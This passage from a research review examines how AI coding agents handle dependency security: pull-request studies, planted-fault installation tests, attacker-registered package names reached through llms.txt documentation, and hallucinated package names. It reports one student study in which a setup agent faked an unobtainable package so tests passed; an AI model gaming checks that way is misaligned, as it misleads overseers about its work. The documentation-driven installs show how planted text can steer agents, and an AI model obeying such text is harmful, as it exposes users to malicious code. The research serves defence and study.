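Agents did better than people on this measure, with smells in 2.9% of their pull requests compared with 4.6% of human ones. Most of the difference came from code that runs arbitrary text as a program and from hard-coded credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Claude Code had the highest rate, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and longer contributions are more likely to contain at least one smell. Counted per line, the differences between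 people and each agent were negligible.

Kraishan found credentials by simple text matching, which can't distinguish a live password from a placeholder. Sakib and colleagues judged only 74 of 272 apparent secrets to be genuine, so many of the credentials Kraishan found may have been harmless too. The agent and human samples are also not fully matched, because only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human sample. The overall agent rate seems to include the others.

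*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, points the other way. Commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced flaws that Semgrep could detect at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written only by people. For commits that a person and an agent wrote together, the figures imply a rate only about 1.2 times that of people alone. Agents may write safer code when a person takes part, but people may also choose to take part when security matters and let agents work alone on casual experiments.

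The different settings could explain much of the disagreement. Kraishan's repositories all had more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), and many probably had maintainers who reviewed contributions. A user who lets an agent write everything may have no reviewer.

The most closely matched comparison concerns sustainability rather than security. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) pairs 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository and period. The code sets up servers and other cloud resources. Agents introduced what the paper calls sustainability smells in 10.4% of pull requests, and people did in 10.3%. The smells depended mainly on the repository and the task, and arose mostly when someone created new infrastructure. An unmatched comparison could therefore make agents look careless just because people used them for more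 new infrastructure.

All these AIDev samples probably describe agents from around the first half of 2025. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Semgrep flagged 23% of the programs even when the researchers asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid. The researchers had selected requests that tended to produce flaws, so 23% is not the rate in ordinary use. They also had no human programmers write the same programs.

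None of these comparisons measured verification, because a finished change does not show whether its author looked a package up first.

### What can distort these comparisons

The most obvious problem with these comparisons is that the tasks may differ. Singla and colleagues warn that they do not know whether people and agents were doing the same jobs under the same constraints. Kraishan suggests that people may give agents small, well-specified tasks, which would make agents look safer. Agents could also look less safe if people hand over large changes that they don't want to make themselves.

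Reviewers can also distort the results, because they reject some work before researchers count its failures. Kraishan measured how often accepted contributions were reverted within 90 days. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 12.5% for Copilot and 11.5% for people. But maintainers had accepted 83% of the Codex pull requests, 43% of Copilot's and 76% of the human ones. Copilot's work went through much harsher selection, so the similar reversion rates for Copilot and people don't mean that their work was equally good when submitted. Even unaccepted pull requests may have been filtered, since users can fix or discard an agent's work before submitting it.

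Researchers may also attribute a choice to the agent when it came from the user's prompt. If a user asks for a specific old version of a package and the agent installs it, the finished change looks the same as if the agent had picked that version itself. Researchers need the conversation as well as the finished change to tell these cases apart.

Finally, some authorship labels are wrong. A programmer may let an agent write a change and submit it under their own name, while an agent's pull request may contain a person's commits. If mislabelled contributions are otherwise typical of whoever really wrote them, the effect is simple to calculate:

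observed gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true gap

Here *a* is the share of work labelled as human that agents wrote, and *b* is the share of work labelled as agent-written that people wrote. If *a* were 20% and *b* were 10%, the 0.82-point gap in vulnerable dependencies would correspond to a true gap of about 1.17 points. Such mislabelling makes people and agents look more alike than they are, which is especially a problem for a study that treats similarity as a sign of imitation.

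Even if the labels were correct, the people in AIDev would be the wrong comparison group for that purpose. They contribute to fairly popular repositories, whereas a model learns from all sorts of public code, including abandoned projects and tutorials. An agent could therefore imitate its training data faithfully and still be more careless than these contributors. Choosing a suitable comparison group is part of the larger problem of separating imitation from other causes.

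### Unclaimed packages installed inside companies

In August 2026, the security researcher Alon Hertz reported registering unclaimed package names that appeared in documentation, after which agents inside large companies installed the packages. The names came from llms.txt files, which websites publish to give AI agents a short guide to their products. The Japanese trade article *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) describes the research in detail. Hertz surveyed about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 of these files from 6,214 working domains. The files contained more than 237 references to packages or web addresses that anyone could claim. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* credits the work to a firm called Pandex. It lists mistyped names, packages that no longer exist and software that has moved elsewhere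 among the causes of these unclaimed references.

Hertz registered some of the unclaimed package names and uploaded harmless code that sent a message, or callback, when installed. The first callback came within four minutes, from a network that Hertz identified as belonging to a Fortune 500 company. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports a few dozen more callbacks. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the packages also recorded which process started each installation, and that these records pointed to Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

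A callback proves that the package's code ran on a machine with internet access, where a malicious package could also have run with the installer's permissions. If accurate, the process record also shows that the installation started from within an agent. Earlier experiments of this kind provided weaker evidence. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado registered `huggingface-cli`, a package name that language models had repeatedly invented, and saw 30,000 downloads in three months. Nobody knows how many came from agents, from people following a chatbot's advice, or from people who made the same mistake unaided.

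But a callback does not show why the agent ran the command. Its user may have named the package or approved the installation, and the machine may have been a disposable test environment with nothing worth stealing. The agent may also have found the name in ordinary documentation, which could contain the same mistake as an llms.txt file. Ahrefs, a company that sells web analytics, found that 97% of the llms.txt files on sites it tracks received no visits in May 2026. Large companies' files may get more visits, but the figure is a reason not to assume that every installation began with an llms.txt file.

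The callbacks also can't show how often agents install packages carelessly, because agents that saw the command and refused to run it sent nothing. They don't show that the agents that ran it had skipped every check, either. An agent that checked whether the package existed would have found it, because Hertz had just registered it. Comparing the name with the vendor's website would have exposed Tschacher's misspelled packages, but not this one, because the wrong name was on the vendor's own site. The agent would have needed to notice that the package was new or that its publisher had no connection to the vendor.

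Hertz ran a separate test that addresses some of these doubts. According to 三村, it covered five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents. In some cases, agents given only a vendor's name found its documentation themselves and installed an unregistered package that the documentation mentioned. This shows that agents can get from documentation to installation without a user supplying the package name. Controlled installation tests can also measure how often agents stop to check.

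Hertz found that someone had already registered an npm package under the name of a command in a tool from Clerk, a login service. Agents could take that name from Clerk's documentation, and the impostor package sent information about the user's machine to an outsider. Clerk has since changed the documentation to name the correct package explicitly.

These installations resemble a programmer pasting a command from a README. But they are weak evidence that agents learned the habit from programmers, because training to follow instructions could produce the same behaviour. People also have reason to trust a vendor's official documentation, and we cannot tell from Hertz's callbacks how many people would have checked the package first.

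## Controlled tests of what agents check before installing software

Researchers measure how often agents check before installing software by giving them projects that contain a known problem, or evidence worth checking, and recording what the agents do.

In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested agents on small, working Python projects, after planting a fault in an ordinary file of each one, such as the README or the list of required packages. They gave every agent the same request to read the project's files, install everything the project needs and confirm that its main module loads. The request did not mention security.

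The test covered nine pairings of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 ran in Claude Code, and Opus and Sonnet also ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Three OpenAI models ran in Codex CLI. The ninth pairing was the editor Cursor on its automatic setting, which chooses a model for each request. The test had twelve scenarios, one of them in two versions, and each pairing attempted each version 10 or 30 times.

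Bagmar and Saraf scored most runs by inspecting what the agent had installed, in which version and from which registry. They also searched the transcript for warnings. An agent caught a fault only if it avoided or flagged it before installing anything. In the four scenarios built on a single wrong name, nobody had registered the names, so any attempt to install one counted as a failure. These are the totals for all nine pairings:

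| Planted fault | Caught before installation |
|---|---|
| Swapped letters in the project's dependency file | 270 of 270 |
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 |
| README and dependency file disagree about a name | 90 of 90 |
| Error message recommends an undeclared package | 90 of 90 |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 |
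| 377 misspellings in one list | 44 of 90 |
| Extra registry, needed for one package, replaces another | 55 of 90 |
| Unfamiliar registry at a public web address | 30 of 90 |
| Build file that changes the registry | 30 of 90 |
| Extra registry named inside the dependency list | 25 of 90 |
| Unfamiliar registry on the user's own machine | 17 of 90 |
| Version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 |

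Agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings. They did worse on plausible variants, although Cursor alone accounted for 28 of the 53 failures on those. Agents were no more alert when given a long list of misspellings, which three pairings never caught.

Untrusted sources were much harder to catch. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught all five registry faults across its 50 runs, while the other eight pairings caught them in 107 of 400 runs (27%). Caution may have played little part in some of those successes. When an extra registry also offered a tampered copy of a public package, some agents avoided the copy by splitting the installation into separate commands. Bagmar and Saraf report that the agents did this to prevent version conflicts, and that the same model followed the README word for word in other runs.

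The researchers chose ten popular packages and had each project specify a version with a published flaw. The agents installed the vulnerable version every time. Installing what a project specifies is a reasonable default, but the agents could have warned the user first. The models could describe these flaws when asked about them directly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why they gave no warning.

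A follow-up experiment suggests that agents depend heavily on what the installer displays. Bagmar and Saraf told Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions in each of three ecosystems. Python's pip and Rust's Cargo print nothing about known flaws, and neither model mentioned any when using them. npm prints a security report after installing. Opus relayed its warning all 20 times, and GPT-5.5 did so once. Both models installed the vulnerable version in every case.

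Agents can check packages much more thoroughly. In the runs where Opus refused the registry on the user's machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. It stopped after finding that the package would search for passwords and access keys. Few programmers inspect a package this closely before installing it.

All the agents also ignored the error message that recommended an undeclared package. The transcripts show that they distrusted the instruction because it came from a program's output and appeared nowhere in the project's documentation. The same models accepted equally unsupported instructions from a README or a dependency list. This fits the idea that agents install carelessly because they treat a project's files as part of what the user wants. A general habit of installing whatever they see suggested would explain the results less well.

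No human programmers attempted these scenarios, so the results do not show whether agents are more careless than people. Most scenarios also had only one example, repeated ten times. Repetition shows that an agent behaves consistently on that example, but a different registry address or build file might give a different rate.

### Why a late warning counts as a failure

In 68 of the 91 failures on single wrong names, the agent noticed the problem after it had tried to install the package. Bagmar and Saraf still counted these as failures, because malicious code could have run and copied the user's passwords before the warning appeared.

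The late corrections may overstate how often agents would catch a misspelled name in a real attack. Because the misspelled packages did not exist, the registry would have returned an error, which could have alerted the agent. If an attacker had registered the name, the installation would have succeeded and the agent might not have noticed the mistake.

A late warning is more useful for a vulnerable version, because the flaw does no harm until somebody exploits the program that contains it, and the user has time to upgrade. Opus 4.8 named the flaw after installing in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, while the other seven pairings never mentioned it. None of the 270 runs included a check before installation, but in 43 of them the agent told the user about the flaw afterward.

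### The same model in a different harness

Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 identical copies of a project in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. The model caught the registry on the user's own machine in all 10 Claude Code runs, but in only 9 of 30 Copilot CLI runs. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

Sonnet 4.6 did better in Claude Code on some tests and in Copilot CLI on others. When the unfamiliar registry had a public web address, Sonnet caught it in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI but in none of the 10 in Claude Code. It caught the altered build file in all 10 runs in Claude Code but never in Copilot CLI. On the two harder kinds of misspelling, it caught 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI and 37 of 60 in Claude Code.

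Bagmar and Saraf attribute Opus's success in Claude Code to a pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on a suspected problem. They attribute Sonnet's success in Copilot CLI to built-in instructions that lead the model to treat unknown web domains with caution. The Copilot CLI explanation fits the results well, because the models there caught the public address every time and almost never the local one. The Claude Code explanation is less certain, because all the runs were non-interactive, so no user was there to read an approval request. The two harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, as well as in how they handle commands. The experiment therefore shows that the harness matters, but not which part of it is responsible.

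The local registry is also a debatable test of carelessness. Developers often run a private registry on their own machine, and Bagmar and Saraf leave this scenario out of a later experiment because an agent could reasonably assume the local registry was a private one. Some of the 21 misses in Copilot CLI may therefore have been reasonable guesses. The public address does not have this problem, so Sonnet's result is the stronger evidence that harnesses matter.

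Training data cannot explain either reversal, because the model was the same in both harnesses. A model may have learned both to trust a README and to inspect a package, and the harness may affect which it does. A test in one harness therefore cannot establish what a model inherited from its training data. This is a particular problem for the OpenAI models, which missed most of the source faults but ran only in Codex CLI.

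### Whether agents read evidence of origin

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents notice signs of danger, while Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether they look at signs of safety, such as the provenance signals that some projects publish. Shan used four kinds of signal: a signature on the release, a list of the software's components, a statement of the project's official channels, and a build attestation, which is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a file.

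The study used six research projects, three from high-performance computing and three from quantum computing. Shan drew them at random from a list of 87 and screened out those that an agent could not plausibly install. Each project had nine versions. One was unmodified, four contained one signal each, and one contained all four. Two had a signature or attestation from the wrong identity, as a forged release would. In the ninth, the project's descriptive files contradicted one another.

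Shan gave copies of these projects to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, with instructions to install them. The study used two harnesses, only one of which required approval before each command. Shan pre-registered the study by depositing the hypothesis, measures and analysis plan before the first trial, so that nobody could pick a more striking measure afterwards. The containers logged which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, so the results don't depend on the agent's own account.

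In 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the agent opened a signal before installing the software or ending the session. It never ran a command to test one, so it never verified a signal or detected a forgery.

The 0.5% rate understates how often a capable agent opens a signal, because 1,200 of the trials used Qwen2.5-Coder, which typically finished in two steps and never opened one. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for all nine openings, a rate of 2.5% in its own trials. In three of the nine, the session ended before Sonnet installed anything.

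Agents opened a signal in 8 of the 1,344 trials with added signals and in none of the 384 trials with unmodified projects, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.50). This comparison needs care because Shan had added no signals to the unmodified projects, so agents had little or nothing of the kind to open there. The important result is that agents rarely opened the signals Shan had added.

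Shan also ran a small supplementary test on stronger models, using only the unmodified projects and those with all four signals. Claude Fable 5 opened no signals in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 none in 72, and the open model Kimi K2.6 one in 72. A $100 spending cap ended Fable's trials early. These samples are too small to show that frontier models never open signals. GPT-5.6 had only 36 trials with any signals present, and zero in 36 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Fable refused to install in 6 of its 50 trials. Shan counts a refusal as caution, not checking, when the agent has opened no signals.

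### What Shan's conditions leave out

The containers had no network access, so an agent could not look up the publisher or find a second copy of the signing key. Most installation commands failed because they could not download other packages the project needed. Shan scored the decision to run the command, whether or not the command worked.

The agents also installed from a folder that was already on the machine. Shan had signed a separate archive of the source code, so a valid signature would have authenticated the archive and only indirectly the folder. The public key was in the same copy of the project, so an attacker who changed the files could also have changed the key. A careful agent could therefore have had a sensible reason to skip the signature check. There is no sign that these agents considered this, but a test with an independently published key would be fairer.

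A script approved all 4,498 requests in the harness that asked for permission. Agents opened signals before installing in 3 of 960 trials in that harness and 6 of 960 in the other. Having to wait for approval evidently did not make agents check, which is some evidence against the idea that a pause alone explained Opus's caution in Claude Code. But agents opened signals so rarely in both harnesses that the study could have missed a real effect, and it did not test what happens when a person refuses a request.

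The sample is narrow, with six projects from two specialised fields, and all nine openings came from two of those projects. Agents might never have learned to use these signals because they are rare in such fields. Shan had earlier checked 30 projects of this kind and found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with a list of components. Public text may contain few examples of anyone testing a signature before installing research software. But a model might also skip the test because nobody asked for it, or because it would not help the installation succeed, and the trials do not distinguish between these reasons.

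### Package names that never existed

Models also sometimes recommend plausible-sounding packages that do not exist, a mistake with no close human counterpart. An attacker can then register the name and supply the code. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes invented names as the latest form of an older attack that relies on confusing package names. One example on PyPI is `celery-beats`, which a defender has registered to warn users that they probably wanted `django-celery-beat`.

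People also misremember package names, but a name such as `scikit` refers to a real library. A model can combine familiar parts into a new name and may give the same name to thousands of users.

The best-known measurement of how often models recommend nonexistent packages is by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five models available in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, did no worse than the commercial ones.

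These rates depend on how researchers count. Churilov's earlier versions reported higher rates, 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they treated module names in correct code as wrong package names. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that some earlier methods counted modules that come with a programming language as hallucinated packages. This inflated the rate in Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points. Djire and colleagues tested only small open models, and Churilov found no such modules among the names in the newer test, so the correction does not apply to the 3.6% to 5.0% rates.

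Churilov found 104 package names that all five tested models invented. The models may have learned from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name used in code. If so, some of the invented names are human shorthand that the models used as actual package names. The models may also have applied a common naming pattern where it did not fit. Churilov did not test either explanation.

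An invented package name is dangerous only if somebody registers it. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (about 1%) had appeared on a registry within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that registries had already removed or replaced because they contained malware.

### When an agent can look the name up

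Churilov's models answered from memory, but a coding agent can search the web or query a registry. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how much these lookups matter for a similar mistake. To download a project from GitHub, an agent needs the name of the account that owns it, but users often give only the project's name. When asked for the download command, six models gave a wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025, and 0.9% of the time for five famous ones from 2013 to 2018.

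The older projects were also much more popular, so age is not the only difference between the groups. But a model cannot have learned who owns a project that appeared after its training data ended. It often used the project's name as the owner's name too. Careless examples in the training data are not needed to explain this, because the model doesn't know the owner and produces a plausible substitute.

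Spira and colleagues then ran three models in Cursor's command-line agent. The agent named the right owner in 877 of 939 attempts when it had searched the web first, and in 4 of 442 when it had not. The researchers did not control when it searched, so the cases may differ in other ways, but the gap is so wide that searching almost certainly helped. The unsafe action is downloading from a guessed address when the agent could have searched.

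An agent setting up an existing project has better clues about which package to install. As a control, Bagmar and Saraf used a project whose code relied on Celery, a Python library for running background tasks, but whose documentation did not name any package to install. All seven models inferred the right name from the code in every run. This was an easy case, because Celery is well known and its package has the same name as the library in code. Still, it shows why the rates from Churilov's questions do not apply directly to agents. Twist and Zhang also found that very few of agents' pull requests add a library, which would give agents fewer occasions to invent a name.

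Agents that cannot obtain a package may write a fake one instead. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a small student study, tested a setup agent on projects that needed an unobtainable package. In all 16 runs without a rule against faking packages, the agent wrote a stand-in that made the tests pass. This looks more like the result of rewarding passed tests than of copying a common human habit.

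### Outdated versions from memory

Version numbers are a clearer sign that training data affects what agents install. *YUL* gave agents 60 programming tasks that did not mention any package, and checked whether the agents requested the newest release of the package they chose. Claude Opus 5.5 requested an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

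The rate of outdated versions depended on how the agent entered the version. Python and JavaScript have tools that look up the newest release, and the agents requested no outdated versions there. In GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project, whoever sets up the jobs types each component's version by hand. Both agents relied on memory and entered outdated versions in all 60 runs. In one case, they wrote version 4 for a component whose latest release was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions lowers the rates to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

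An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose an old one so that it would work with other software. But the result supports the idea that outdated memory contributed to the higher rate of known-vulnerable versions that Singla and colleagues found in agents' pull requests.

Models differed in how often they looked up a version. For Java projects, Opus consulted the public registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14 of 30.

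### Why agents might catch bad names and miss bad sources

Bagmar and Saraf suggest that training data explains why agents recognise misspelled package names as attacks but accept extra registries. Security advisories repeatedly discuss misspelled packages, so models have read about them as a danger. Extra registries mostly appear in public files as routine configuration, and malicious uses are rare.

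Adding a registry is routine. Bagmar and Saraf's GitHub searches found thousands of README and requirements files that do it, and the address of PyTorch's registry alone appears in more than 10,000 requirements files. Excluding well-known alternatives such as PyTorch's, they estimate that between one thousand and a few thousand projects per ecosystem use a source they class as untrusted. Far more projects request vulnerable versions. For 20 popular packages in each ecosystem, they found requests for recent vulnerable releases in roughly 155,000 Python projects and 519,000 npm projects. These numbers are approximate because GitHub's search results change and include copies.

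Bagmar and Saraf call their explanation a hypothesis, and the counts cannot confirm it. The counts describe public files in 2026, which may differ from what any of these models learned from. Nobody counted the advisories, or compared how common public warnings are about misspellings and about extra registries. Warnings about extra registries do exist. For example, *Package Search Help*, from the package host Cloudsmith, quotes pip's documentation as calling the use of an extra registry for private packages "unsafe".

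The result for vulnerable versions also fits the hypothesis poorly. Advisories list these versions by number, and the models could recall the flaws, yet no agent refused to install one in 270 runs. Published warnings are evidently not enough to make an agent cautious. Requests for vulnerable versions may be so common in public files that they outweigh the advisories, but until somebody measures both, an explanation that can appeal to either will fit almost any result.

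The protection against misspellings is also less general than the Python results suggest. When Bagmar and Saraf tested one misspelled npm package, Opus caught it every time, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed it without comment. npm has had many publicised attacks of this kind, so one would expect the advisories to help there as well, but a single package name is weak evidence either way.

A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a model that has seen `transformers` spelled correctly many thousands of times can recognise `tranformers` as a mistake without having read any advisory. It cannot judge an unfamiliar registry this way, because the address does not show who runs it. This would also explain why agents had more trouble with `azurecore`, which looks as natural as the real name. It does not explain why agents accepted versions that the models knew were vulnerable. Bagmar and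 Saraf found that telling Sonnet to check versions made it refuse one, so the models probably did not use that knowledge when given only a plain setup request.

Trusting an extra registry may also be a reasonable inference, since most are legitimate. An agent that learned this from public files learned something true, but trusting extra registries still exposes it to the rare malicious registry.

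Bagmar and Saraf also argue that agents reverse the human pattern, since misspelled packages are among the most effective attacks on people and the least effective on agents. The comparison is loose because Tschacher's experiment gave no error rate for people and involved names they got wrong themselves, whereas the agents were reading a name somebody else had misspelled. Nobody has tested whether programmers who paste the same line from the README would catch the misspelling more or less often than the agents did.

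## How a study could separate imitation from other causes

An agent has inherited a habit from its training data if it would have acted differently after training on data that showed different habits. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test such claims by editing the training documents, retraining the model on them, and measuring how much its behaviour changes. The behaviour doesn't have to disappear, because the edited documents may be only one of its causes. Suppose an agent installs packages without checking them 80% of the time, and an otherwise identical agent trained on more careful examples does so 60% of the time. The change in examples then accounts for 20 percentage points, and the remaining 60 may have other causes.

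Comparing agents with people cannot supply that number. If programmers and agents both skipped the check 80% of the time, the programmers might do so because checking interrupts their work, and the agents because their training never rewarded it. The rates would then match even though the agents had not inherited the habit. The rates could also differ widely even if the model had learned everything from people, because it learns from what people write down, which can differ from what they do.

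### Retraining on different examples

Retraining a model without the insecure examples isolates their effect, provided that nothing else changes. Improta and colleagues did this for insecure code by filtering the data used to fine-tune a small model. No published study appears to have done it for unsafe actions.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that developers often cannot afford to fully retrain a model for every data mixture they want to compare. Nadkarni and colleagues reduce the cost by starting from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and retraining only on an edited version of the data that came next. Outsiders can do this only if the developer has published the checkpoints and the data, and He and colleagues point out that a model's output cannot be reliably traced to its sources when the training data is undisclosed.

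The main confound is that a filter removes other content along with the habit and shrinks the training set. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) dealt with the smaller training set in an experiment on hazardous biology. Its strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, so the filtered model saw some of the remaining text again to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion training tokens.

Other side effects are harder to control. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. Some of the models trained without those sentences correctly answered questions that the model trained on the full data got wrong. The researchers think removing "Warsaw", for example, removed a tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

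Filtering works best when the unwanted material has a recognisable subject. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medical text from pre-training and found that their largest filtered models would need about 7,000 times as much computation to regain the lost ability. But skipping a check isn't a subject, so a filter for unchecked installations would have to remove almost every document with an install command, and the resulting model might be unable to install anything.

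Rewriting the documents avoids this problem. Researchers could take a sample of setup guides, add a step that looks up the package before installing it, and train one model on the original guides and another on the rewritten ones. A third model, trained with the installation passages removed, would help to interpret the result. If the model trained on the original guides were no more careless than the third model, but the model trained on the rewritten guides were more careful, the original guides would have failed to teach care but would not have taught carelessness.

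A small effect would still be hard to interpret, because models also learn from indirect evidence. In one of Sindlinger and colleagues' models, removing the sentences that supported the tested facts lowered accuracy on those facts only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Post-training can also hide an effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that filtering discussion of AI out of the pre-training data had small benefits, which shrank after post-training. Researchers should therefore test the model before and after post-training.

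### Comparing a model before and after post-training

If a habit is already present before post-training, rewards cannot have created it. If it appears only afterwards, that suggests, but does not prove, that post-training caused it.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), a study of 32 human-like biases, shows why comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can mislead about the source of a bias. One of the biases was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, one measure of it rose from −0.03 to 0.50 when the researchers fine-tuned the model T5, and fell from 0.04 to −0.32 when they fine-tuned OLMo. From these changes alone, the fine-tuning data would seem to be the cause. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the other's data. Most versions of T5 still had a positive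 score and most versions of OLMo a negative one, so the direction depended mainly on the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a tendency that each model already had.

Across all 32 biases, models with the same pre-training also resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. This is the closest evidence that human-like habits can come from pre-training, but T5 and OLMo also differ in size and design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their training data. It also left out reinforcement learning, the stage most likely to discourage checks that earn no reward.

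Nobody appears to have made this comparison for installation habits. One difficulty is that a model fresh from pre-training often can't operate a harness. Researchers could instead give each checkpoint the same partial record of a session and compare the probabilities it assigns to a lookup and to an immediate installation.

### Comparing many habits at once

Researchers could also choose, say, 50 coding habits, count how often the careless version of each appears in an open corpus, and check whether the most common careless versions are also the most common in code written by an agent trained on that corpus. A strong correlation would be hard to attribute to chance, and this test needs no retraining.

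The main confound is convenience. Programmers and agents could both often use a weak setting because it is the default, as ECB mode is in Java, without agents imitating programmers. It would help to separate these causes by comparing a habit across programming languages where it is equally convenient but more common in one language's public code.

Studies of factual knowledge have used this method. A 2023 paper by Kandpal and colleagues, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that models answer a question correctly more often when the people or things in it appear together more often in the training data. But when Nadkarni and colleagues edited documents in which they appeared together and retrained the model, the edits did not fully explain the model's factual knowledge. No comparable study of agents' habits seems to exist. Bagmar and Saraf counted a few installation patterns in public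 files, but the models they tested were trained on undisclosed data.

### Tracing an action to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one document had been missing from its training data, without retraining the model. They rely on the fact that training on a document pushes the model's internal numbers in a particular direction. If the same direction makes a careless install command more probable, the document gets a positive score. In symbols:

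influence = *a*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *d*

Here *d* is the direction in which the document pushes the model, and *a* is the direction that makes the command more probable. *H* measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists movement in each direction. Suppose a model had only two internal numbers and equal resistance in both directions. If a README pushed them by 2 and 1, and *a* was 3 and −1, the score would be 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Because the score is positive, the README would have made the command more likely.

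Real models have billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so researchers must approximate *H*, and they usually have to calculate *d* for every document they consider. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings tested. The mathematics assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would improve the model, but developers rarely train that far. The method also scores documents one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of thousands of similar guides.

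Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to confirm that a small model learned certain grammatical patterns and facts from particular sentences, then checked whether the scores ranked those sentences among the ten most influential. For the easiest pattern, up to 86% of the top ten were the right kind of sentence. For words like "himself", the share was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35%. In one model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris without France.

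An agent's unsafe action would probably be harder to trace to training documents than a fact would be. The highest-ranked documents might mention the same package, whether or not they showed anyone checking it. Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring each document twice, once for a session in which the agent looks up the package and once for a session in which it installs the package immediately, and then ranking documents by the difference.

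In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) used influence functions on code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to detect batches of prompts that lead to insecure code. They did not have the models' training data, so they estimated *H* from a public code collection instead. A study tracing a habit to the documents it came from would need the actual training data.

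### Changing the surroundings or the participants

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and replace the repository or the harness. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports a repository swap for insecure code, and Bagmar and Saraf ran two models in two harnesses each. A repository swap isolates context copying if the two versions differ only in the relevant code. A harness swap is less precise because two commercial harnesses differ in several ways. Researchers could fix this by changing one feature of an open harness at a time.

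These swaps cannot show where a model's own tendencies came from. If an agent skips checks in an empty project and in every harness, its training is probably responsible, but the cause could be human examples, rewards or training to follow instructions.

Giving people and agents identical tasks would show whether they behave similarly in the first place. Researchers have not yet done this with planted installation faults. The main confound is that people may behave differently in a study, as participants in the Android experiment did when they used code they would have rejected for a real app. The study's participants would also differ from the people whose writing the model learned from.

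Comparing which mistakes programmers and agents make would be more informative than comparing how often they make them. If programmers missed misspelled names but questioned unfamiliar registries, and agents did the reverse, the agents could hardly be copying what programmers do.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about which changes would affect an agent's unsafe installations:

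| Explanation | What should make a clear difference | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Training documents that show the check | Replacing careless files in the project |
| Context copying | Replacing careless files in the project | Changes to an empty project's harness |
| Following instructions | A README that asks for the check | Setup guides in pre-training that show the check |
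| Rewards for results alone | Rewarding necessary checks | A new harness with the same permissions |
| Harness | Moving the same model to another harness | Retraining the model |
| Outdated knowledge | Supplying current package information | More examples of careful people |

Outdated knowledge, such as the old version numbers that agents recalled in the *YUL* tests, also comes from training data. Newer data would correct the version without making the agent more likely to look it up, so a study should record separately which version the agent used and whether it looked the version up.

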